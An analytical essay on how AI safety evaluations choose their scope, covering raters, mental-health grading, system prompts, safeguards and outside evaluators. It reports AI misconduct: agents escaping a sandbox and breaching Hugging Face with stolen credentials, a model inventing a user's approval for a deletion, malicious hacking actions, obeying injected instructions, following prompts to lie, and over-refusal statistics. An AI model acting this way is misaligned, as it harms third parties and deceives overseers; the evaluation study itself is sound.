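Most safety tests use raters who have no particular connection to the harm. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 such raters to study how they reach their judgments about AI-generated images. The raters were split into 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 images generated from requests designed to provoke bad results. They scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and they could add a comment.

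On average, raters thought the images would be more harmful to others than to themselves, and the size of this difference varied between demographic groups. A rating of "harmful" may therefore reflect the rater's own reaction or a guess about someone else's. Evaluators who ask only whether an image is harmful can't tell which.

In their 5,372 comments, raters also reacted to things the official categories left out. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, and many of these were about images that raters had not marked as harmful. Distorted faces disturbed people even in images without violence. One rater found an image scary because most people would mistake the red paint in it for blood.

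The comments don't represent the raters equally, since a third of the raters wrote none and 90 wrote more than 20 each. The 30 groups also leave out people over 65, because the oldest generation included was Generation X, whose members are now at most about 61. With about 21 people per group, the study is better at showing that judgments differ than at measuring what any one group thinks.

Wang and colleagues wanted a wide range of experiences rather than a representative sample, and these aims can conflict. KORA can optionally match its simulated children to the US census. In an example with 60 scenarios for each risk, the two smallest racial groups get three scenarios each. If a model failed one of these groups in 30% of scenarios, a set of three would contain no failures about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). A proportional sample is right for estimating how the average child fares,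 but evaluators who want to compare groups need roughly equal numbers of scenarios for each.

Evaluators who use a model to grade answers are still choosing whose views count, because the model applies the views of the people who wrote its grading rules to every answer.

### Whether mental health tests reward caution

People can also disagree about what a good answer is. In *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that has built mental health tests with clinical researchers, argues that such tests favor the wrong answers. It gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I've been feeling hopeless lately." A reply that expresses sympathy and gives the number of a crisis line passes a typical test. A therapist would ask what the person feels hopeless about and since when. But a model that responds this way has more chances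 to say something wrong, so a company that trains its models to pass the test may end up with models that give the generic reply.

In CIP's other examples, the models are too helpful rather than too cautious, which a safety test with the right grading rules would catch. In one, a user who hasn't slept for two nights asks which city would be best for a new restaurant chain, and most models help her choose without recognizing the signs of mania. In another, a user who has washed his hands twenty times that day asks which soap to use, and many models recommend one. CIP also reports that models' safety scores on one test rose from 54.5% to 68.8% when their instructions described expert therapeutic practice, so moving toward good care improved the safety score, at least on that test.

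Anthropic's tests address part of the criticism. They count unnecessary refusals, and Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless questions about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt and 0.45% on claude.ai. Anthropic's reviewers also praised the model for asking users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, and faulted it for sometimes reinforcing users' fears about seeking help. But a reply that offers only a helpline is not a refusal, so it could do well on both scores for single requests. Its weaknesses are likely to show only in the longer test conversations.

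CIP's strongest example is a migrant worker in the Gulf who describes sixteen-hour shifts and fears deportation if he asks for help. A model that refers him to a therapist meets the usual safety criteria, although he could lose his job and his right to stay if he followed that advice. Those criteria are written for someone who can safely use the local health system. CIP would add tests of how closely an answer matches expert practice. It acknowledges that these would also contain value judgments, because test writers in Massachusetts and Seoul would define a good conversation differently.

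### Two precedents from medicine

Medical researchers have dealt for much longer with the consequences of leaving groups out of tests. Gaikwad recounts that from 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. Officials first defended the rule as a way to protect these women. As a result, data on doses, benefits and side effects came mostly from men. When the FDA reversed the policy, it acknowledged that testing on such a uniform group had in effect fitted drugs to middle-aged white men.

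His other example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on people with light skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. Other researchers had documented the effect of skin color in 2005, but the problem remained.

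In both cases, the tests were sound for the people they included but didn't reveal the risks to anyone else. The closest parallel in AI is the age limit on claude.ai. Like the FDA's rule, it may protect the people it excludes, but it also gives Anthropic less reason to learn how its product affects them. Doctors kept prescribing the drugs to women, however, while Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use claude.ai, though some presumably do.

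The comparison with drug trials is weaker in other respects. A drug trial can injure a pregnant woman or her child, but a test with a simulated teenager endangers nobody, so AI evaluators can't justify leaving out a group for its own protection. A simulated teenager may also behave unlike any real one, so the test may provide weaker evidence about teenagers than a drug trial that includes women provides about women.

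AI companies can also correct their products faster than hospitals can recalibrate thousands of oximeters. Before releasing Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic changed claude.ai's system prompt to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective. But the oximeter problem lasted fifteen years after the 2005 study mainly because nobody acted on it, and AI companies also have to learn about a fault before they can fix it.

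The biggest difference is that medicine often has an independent measure of the truth. A laboratory can analyze a blood sample and show that an oximeter is wrong. AI evaluators have a similar check for the frying pan advice, since anyone who follows it will get burned, but they have none for pity, on which the disabled raters in *DisaBench* agreed barely more than chance would predict. More raters would show more precisely how opinion divides, but evaluators would still have to decide how many objections make an answer harmful.

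## Which version of the system is tested, and in what setting

Claude may answer a question about injecting a drug differently on claude.ai than in another company's app built on the same model. Both products use the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the software around them differs. Evaluators therefore have to choose a setting as well as a model, and the setting can determine which of two models looks safer.

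### What can vary around one model

The system prompt is the easiest part to change. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the instructions that claude.ai gives Opus 5. One rule is to stop giving precise diet and exercise advice for the rest of a conversation once a user shows signs of disordered eating. A programmer who uses the API starts without any such rules. Companies also revise these prompts after release. Opus 5's scores on claude.ai were reported in a September card, but its November prompt mentions Fable 5.2, which came out two months after that card. Anthropic has therefore changed at least part of the prompt since it reported the scores.

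A deployed system can also include filters and monitoring. Fable's filters pass some requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, which answers instead. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Tools matter because a chatbot that can only write text can at worst recommend a bad purchase, while one that controls a browser can buy the item itself. Conversations range from single questions to long software projects. A company's employees may also use a model before the public does and give it access to the company's code.

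Even with only two options for each of these five factors, evaluators would have 32 settings to test for every model.

### Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt

Anthropic tested five models on single harmful requests. The table shows their harmless response rates, which combine all seven test languages.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai | Failures on the API per failure on claude.ai |
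|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered there | – |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 6.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 4.2 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 2.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 11.3 |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest score on the API, where its failure rate is 5.33%. On claude.ai, its failure rate drops to 0.47% and its score is almost the same as the best model's. For every 10,000 requests like these, Fable 5.1 would give 167 more harmful answers than Opus 5 on the API and 99 fewer on claude.ai.

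The system prompt helps Fable 5.1 so much partly because it largely corrects one common failure, in which the model refuses a request but then adds practical details, as in the answer about safer injections. But Anthropic also changed the prompt before launch in response to faults its reviewers had found in conversations about self-harm. The scores on claude.ai may therefore overstate how well the prompt works against faults nobody has found yet.

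The prompt doesn't help on every topic. With it, the share of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm in which Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout rose from 60% to 94%. In conversations about elections, the share went from 90% to 88%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The prompt also makes the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often on claude.ai. It prevents 486 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and causes 34 unnecessary refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If people made harmless requests on these sensitive subjects more than about 14 times as often as harmful ones, the unnecessary refusals would outnumber the harmful answers it prevented. The prompt could still be worth using, since a harmful answer is usually worse than an unnecessary refusal.

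A prompt can also reverse a ranking on a test of political fairness. Anthropic (2026) measured how often its models acknowledge other viewpoints when answering political requests. On the API, Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than the older Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%), but on claude.ai it did so more often (60.2% against 52.9%). Opus 5's prompt includes an instruction to end persuasive political writing with opposing perspectives. If Sonnet 5.5's prompt includes a similar instruction, the model's score on claude.ai partly measures how well it follows that instruction.

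### Developers and consumers

For someone who uses claude.ai, 99.53% is the more relevant figure. It was measured with a nearly final version of the prompt but without the filters and monitoring that run in the product, so actual protection is probably somewhat better.

A developer building on the API should start from the 94.67% harmless response rate, because Anthropic's safety instructions don't come with the model. But few products run without any system prompt. A shoe shop's assistant might have instructions about returns and sizes and none about self-harm. Its rate could be close to that figure, higher if the model treats drug questions as off-topic, or lower if the prompt tells the model to do whatever customers ask. The developer can find out only by testing the finished product.

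Anthropic encourages developers to add their own safety instructions, especially if users may be in distress. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves part of the work to companies that may not have a policy expert. Someone who talks to the shoe shop's assistant probably doesn't know whether the shop followed the advice, and neither published figure describes the product they are using.

The claude.ai instructions wouldn't suit every product. For Opus 5, they tell the model to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental health crisis. That would probably rule out the direct questions about suicidal thoughts that Anthropic's reviewers praised in Mythos 5.1. A counseling service might want the model to ask them, while a general chatbot with no clinician available might not.

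### The workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested whether models cause unintended harm in simulated office software, such as email, web browsers and sales systems. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran them with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which specifies when the model must stop and ask for approval, for example before making a purchase.

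| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra has a lower overall rate of unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in both settings, but the policy narrows the gap. Sol's rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. The policy removes more than half of Sol's unintended outcomes but only about an eighth of Astra's, presumably because Astra has already learned to be careful.

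A company that writes its own instructions for an agent can learn more from the results without the policy. For an ordinary user, who gets the policy by default, switching from Sol to Astra lowers the rate by 5 points, compared with 15.4 without the policy. A user of Sol without the policy would get about two-thirds of the total improvement by adding the policy alone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely to take such actions. This is true in both settings, but the overview gives no rates for either.

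Among the older models, GPT-5.6 Luna has a higher overall rate than Sol without the policy (19.7% against 18.8%) but a lower one with it (7.2% against 8.0%).

Small changes to a task's instructions can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Evaluators who used only the explicit version might have concluded that the problem was negligible.

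### Why companies test with and without safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic run most of their tests of harmful requests without the filters and monitoring used in the released product. OpenAI says it does this to make sure the model's underlying behavior meets its standard. When a filter misses an attack, the model's refusal may be the only protection left. A filter that blocks a request before it reaches the model would also hide faults that the company could fix in training.

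Testing without safeguards is even more important for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 at most hacking tests without safeguards, but that the two were about equal when safeguards were on. Testing only with safeguards would have hidden this improvement from anyone estimating what an attacker could do after bypassing them.

A test can measure a version of a system that nobody uses. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra deceives users leave out an instruction against deception that all of its own products include. Anthropic tested Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, with its protections against hidden instructions switched off, although users can't switch them off. Attackers succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 in this setting and in none with the strongest safeguards on. The 2.64% figure is useful for improving the model, but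 it overstates the risk to customers who use Cowork.

Tests with safeguards come closer to what users experience, and they can reveal harm that the safeguards cause. The clearest example involves prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that an agent reads while working for someone else. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, and 9.26% succeeded. But of the requests that got a valid response, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter had sent 95% to an older model, Opus 4.8. No attack worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

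A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, again only against Opus 4.8. A filter meant to stop users from hacking other people had apparently made the users' own agents easier to hijack. Gray Swan had trained its original attacker on earlier Claude models, and this may have favored methods that work on Opus 4.8. On another benchmark from the same company, attacks rarely succeeded against either the replacement model or Fable 5.1, and the rates were similar. The problem may therefore be limited to certain attacks, but a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed it.

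Anthropic also has probes that check what an agent reads for hidden instructions. The probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. Adding them also changed which Claude model was the most robust in this test, from Sonnet 5 to Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1's perfect score for avoiding unnecessary refusals on the API comes from tests without filters. Anthropic expects its cybersecurity filters to keep blocking some legitimate work, so security specialists may run into more refusals than they would expect from the score.

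Differences in safeguards also make it harder to compare companies. On nearly the same Gray Swan attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic kept its general filters on but left out its special protections against prompt injection. Since Fable 5.1 did better even without those protections, it may well be more robust, but the size of the gap depends partly on which safeguards each company included.

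The best solution is to test in both settings and publish both results, as Anthropic does for the system prompt and OpenAI for its confirmation policy. This roughly doubles the cost of testing, though evaluators can reuse the questions. If a company can afford only one setting, it has to decide whether finding faults in the model matters more than describing what its customers will experience.

### Long conversations

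A system prompt may have less influence as a conversation gets longer. On claude.ai, Anthropic can add a reminder to a user's message to help the model keep following its instructions in long conversations, which suggests that the company has seen or expects this problem. Tests that use single requests can't show whether the reminder works.

Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes set a limit and relaxed it later in the same conversation. The company's broadest test of alignment has another model investigate Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions, but includes few very long tasks. In these tasks, the software may have to replace earlier messages with a summary, which can change how the model behaves. Anthropic simulates this step but acknowledges that its coverage is limited. Long tests cost more because they use more computing power and give the grader more to read.

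Some harm becomes visible only across several conversations. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI ran its hardest tests on self-harm and violence both with and without this safeguard.

Attackers can also split a task across conversations. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards for Anthropic, broke some hacking tasks into requests that each looked harmless. In four sessions, the testers produced a working attack with help from a second, weaker model. Fable 5.1's individual answers were mostly things Anthropic allows, such as explanations of a type of software flaw, so a test that grades each answer separately would have passed them. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1. If so, the example is stronger evidence of the limits of such tests than of any added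 danger from the model.

### Products built by other firms

Anthropic's main alignment tests focus on the model rather than on products such as Claude Code. Products built by other companies are even harder to represent in tests, because there are many of them and Anthropic doesn't write their system prompts.

A prompt can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to lie, if it judged the lie fairly harmless. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 resisted harmful system prompts slightly less well than the model before it. These results matter little to people on claude.ai, where Anthropic writes the prompt, but a dishonest shop could instruct its assistant to tell every customer that only two pairs are left.

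Anthropic partly addresses this problem by having its investigating model write system prompts for the simulated sessions. It could also publish a harmless response rate for each of a few common types of product, such as a tutor, a companion app and a customer service assistant. The rates would still depend on the chosen prompts, but most developers would find results from a realistic prompt more informative than results from no prompt.

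### Agents that meet other agents

Most tests involve one model and one user, although agents increasingly work alongside other agents. OpenAI built a test in which an agent doing a browsing task can find a message board with posts that encourage it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

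OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often Sol would do this in ordinary use. The test also leaves out agents that work for the same user in the same software, although OpenAI had seen such agents contact each other during internal testing. Anthropic approximates these situations by having its investigating model play the other agents, but warns that the results may not be realistic.

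Realistic tests are difficult because the behavior of a group depends on every agent in it. An agent that behaves well among copies of itself might behave differently around a competitor's model. Evaluators who tested all 45 possible pairs of ten models would still know little about larger groups.

### Use inside the company

A system card usually appears when a model is released, but by then employees may have used the model for some time. They may also give it more access than a customer could, including to the company's code and to systems for training new models. In its August risk report, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. A test run just before public release may come too late for this kind of risk.

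Both companies review models before internal use. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, then restricted access for a period before letting more employees use it as a coding agent. The company also paused internal work with such models until it met the new security rules. OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this stage because of Astra's hacking abilities.

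Internal use also provides evidence that artificial tests can't. Anthropic monitors its models' work for employees, and it found that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In one case, the software required a user's approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. An artificial test might not have covered that deception.

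To predict how Astra would behave, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step of each conversation with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission.

The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, so Astra may have behaved better than it would in real work. Each model also completed only the last step, so the simulation can't show what would have happened if Astra had handled the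 whole task.

OpenAI also warns that these results are better evidence about risks within the company than about safety for the public. Its employees mostly gave Codex engineering tasks, and they know more about AI than most users. A low rate of flags among them is weak evidence of how the same model would treat a shop's customers or a teenager who uses it for companionship.

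## Who sets the scope at AI companies and for outside evaluators

Developers run most of the tests in their system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 cards to the organizations behind them and finds that 68% were the developers' own. Developers also influence many of the others, because outsiders need their permission to test a model before release.

### Decisions inside a company

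Policy staff decide most details of the tests for everyday harms. They write the rules for users and help turn those rules into test requests, fictional users and grading instructions. They have a lot of freedom because the frameworks for catastrophic risks don't specify details such as how many conversations about disordered eating to test.

For catastrophic risks, companies have written down who decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, such as adding or dropping a tracked risk, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Releases follow the same process, with the group reviewing the test results and safeguards and the chief executive deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

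Anthropic's board had a larger role under version 2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Neither company's rules required the consent of a government, an outside evaluator or the people who might be harmed, so OpenAI needed no outside approval when it dropped persuasion from its tracked risks.

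Companies can also loosen their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the institute gave no company a grade above C+. The grades depend on what the institute's reviewers value. A company can have a good reason to change a commitment, for instance if a test does not work, but the company itself judges whether the reason is good enough.

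### Choosing the evaluators and their questions

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company involves outsiders. Some organizations run their own tests in areas such as biosecurity and hacking. Others review OpenAI's methods. Individual experts try the model on tasks from their field and fill in a survey.

Outsiders have different amounts of freedom under these arrangements. When OpenAI was preparing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it ran experiments to find out whether a malicious user could retrain them to be highly capable in biology or hacking. It did this itself because few other organizations have the necessary equipment and skills, and it asked outsiders to review the experiments over several weeks. OpenAI made changes in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. But a reviewer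 who was more worried about people retraining the models to groom children would have found no data on that.

The biology experts who tested GPT-5 had more freedom. OpenAI chose the subject, but the experts chose their own attack scenarios, tried them on a helpful-only version of the model, and rated how much it would help a novice.

In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one is the company's "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it adequately manages an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Another area is whether safeguards survive jailbreaks and prevent the model from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI says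 assessors should be able to "challenge our assumptions". Some of these questions could produce embarrassing answers, but they concentrate on risks that OpenAI already considers important.

A company can also influence the scope by choosing an evaluator with particular interests. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members consider catastrophic AI risks a priority. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that different developers use the same few outside evaluators, which get much of their funding from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. A company that hires several of them may therefore get teams with similar priorities.

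Some evaluators also receive money from the developers whose models they test. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from autonomous AI, relies on donations but accepts free model access and computing credits from companies. Even an unpaid evaluator that wants to test a company's next model has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

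### Model versions, time and permission to publish

The version of a model that a company hands over limits what an evaluator can find out. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received early snapshots as well as final release candidates. For tests of biology and hacking, it also supplies versions with fewer safeguards.

Time limits also matter. METR said it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more effort could have produced higher scores. Its results are therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what the models could do.

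The problem has continued with newer models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers sometimes get days instead of weeks, and often share one connection that limits how many requests they can send. Suppose an evaluator with five days and a limit of 2,000 requests a day wanted to repeat the nine governments' joint exercise, which used 699 requests in each of ten languages. Running everything once would take three and a half days, leaving too little time to run it again and check whether the results were stable. The obvious way to save time would be to drop some languages.

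Confidentiality terms determine which results the public sees. To its credit, OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which few companies do. Under one of them, the evaluator's own findings are confidential, and the evaluator needs written approval before publishing research. The restriction covers results from any model version that is still unreleased on the planned publication date, so someone who tested an early snapshot may need permission to publish the results even after the finished model is released.

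OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review. But the published excerpts don't limit the review to those two grounds, and readers can't know about any reports that OpenAI didn't approve. Another, more permissive excerpt lets researchers publish noncommercial work on generally available versions and lifts most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

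METR accepted a similar restriction for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and look at non-public evidence. METR then wrote each company a private report, and the company could approve non-public evidence for release. This arrangement probably gave METR evidence it would not otherwise have seen, but the public version contains only what the companies agreed to.

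### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would take part in a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its conditions before starting work. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

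| Condition | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Staff | OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends |
| Models | A handful, including at least one that only OpenAI uses |
| Further access | OpenAI decides, and Transluce publishes what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Payment | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment |
| Public report | Transluce writes it, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
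| Results on internal-only models | Transluce can't publish them |
| Complete report | Goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The rule on internal-only models is the most restrictive. If the worst behavior occurs in a model that only employees use, the board committee will learn about it but the public won't. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so they would at least know something was missing. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

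In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors in OpenAI's program have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

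OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot, said nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, and called the partners credible. He also thought the pilot clearly fell short of Altman's promise.

Access to employees matters for scope because employees may know about problems that nobody has written a test for. For example, an assessor who could read the staff discussions of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update might have added a test for it.

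### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Communication with METR was part of the dispute.

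ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say what information was involved.

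Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He said talking to METR was his job. NPR describes him as the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

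The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now hesitate to talk to evaluators, the evaluators will depend more on the topics and documents OpenAI selects.

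### What companies do with the findings

Outside evaluators have little influence if companies ignore what they find. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits can fulfill their role only if the underlying evaluations are rigorous and feed into decisions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, looks for public evidence that such evaluations feed into decisions.

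The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

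The study counted a company as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and credited the finding. The 86% therefore includes any problems that companies fixed without saying so. A fix like the one OpenAI made after SecureBio's finding about DNA screening would count only if OpenAI itself publicly linked it to the finding. The study is stronger evidence that outsiders can't check whether companies respond than that companies rarely respond.

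The study also takes part of its scope from the companies, because it used their public safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard. A serious finding about stereotypes or the pay of data labelers could therefore be missing from the 211. The study recommends formal procedures for access, response and follow-up, modeled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transportation. Those procedures would make findings harder to ignore, but someone would still have to decide which questions evaluators ask.

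### Letting evaluators set their own questions

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. Under this approach, the evaluator checks what the company has claimed, so a harm the company makes no claim about is likely to go unexamined.

Ajeya Cotra of METR considers this the wrong priority. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She wants investigators to form their own hypotheses, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible so other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Publishing it would also help readers recognize evaluators who are too friendly to a company.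 She admits that METR's report on Hugging Face was not fully transparent, because it explained the methods but left out the prompts and code.

Some outside evaluators already set their own scope. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that the institute designs and runs its own evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists what METR thinks assessors should examine: a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. This list is narrow, and an evaluator worried about teenagers or Yoruba speakers would have written a different one.

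Evaluators also have their own interests. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that reports about a frightening new ability get attention in the press and on social media, which pushes evaluators toward dramatic tests. He suggests turning evaluation companies into ordinary contractors, with government institutes and civil society groups deciding which tests to order. This would separate the people who sell tests from those who say which tests are necessary. But the scope of testing might not widen much if the customers worried about the same few dangers.

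### Protecting people who test without an invitation

Independent researchers who test a public product can choose any topic. But they need an account, which the company can suspend, and some of their requests will look like misuse. Stanford HAI, a university institute, reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and found such barriers to independent evaluation. It proposes a "safe harbor", which would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

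This is probably the easiest way to widen the range of harms that people test for, because nobody has to agree on a list in advance. A researcher in Malawi could look into health advice in Tumbuka without persuading a company that it matters. The main objection is that a criminal could pose as a researcher. Companies could require registration for the riskiest subjects and leave most others open.

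A safe harbor wouldn't give researchers access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organizations' systems, outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. For these risks, outsiders need the company's cooperation or a legal right to access.

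### Panels of affected people

A more ambitious proposal is to let the people whom a system might harm help choose what to test. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting rules overlapped by roughly half with the ones Anthropic had written. Anthropic used the public's rules to train a model rather than to choose tests, but a similar vote could rank the harms to test for.

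Affected people have also shaped actual tests, including *DisaBench*, UbuntuGuard and *BanglaBBQ*. For *BanglaBBQ*, Bangladeshi students rejected about one in five of the proposed new stereotypes. In each case, though, researchers had already chosen the test's subject and whom to invite.

Most people can't judge technical risks, such as how likely a model is to help someone make a virus, so experts could estimate the likelihood and the number of victims. A panel of randomly chosen people could then decide how much each kind of harm matters, since virologists have no special authority on how to weigh deaths against cases of depression.

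A panel can decide what share of the budget should go to biological tests without seeing a laboratory protocol, so secrecy is less of a problem than it seems. The panel would have more trouble judging whether a particular test is any good, so specialists with security clearance would have to do that.

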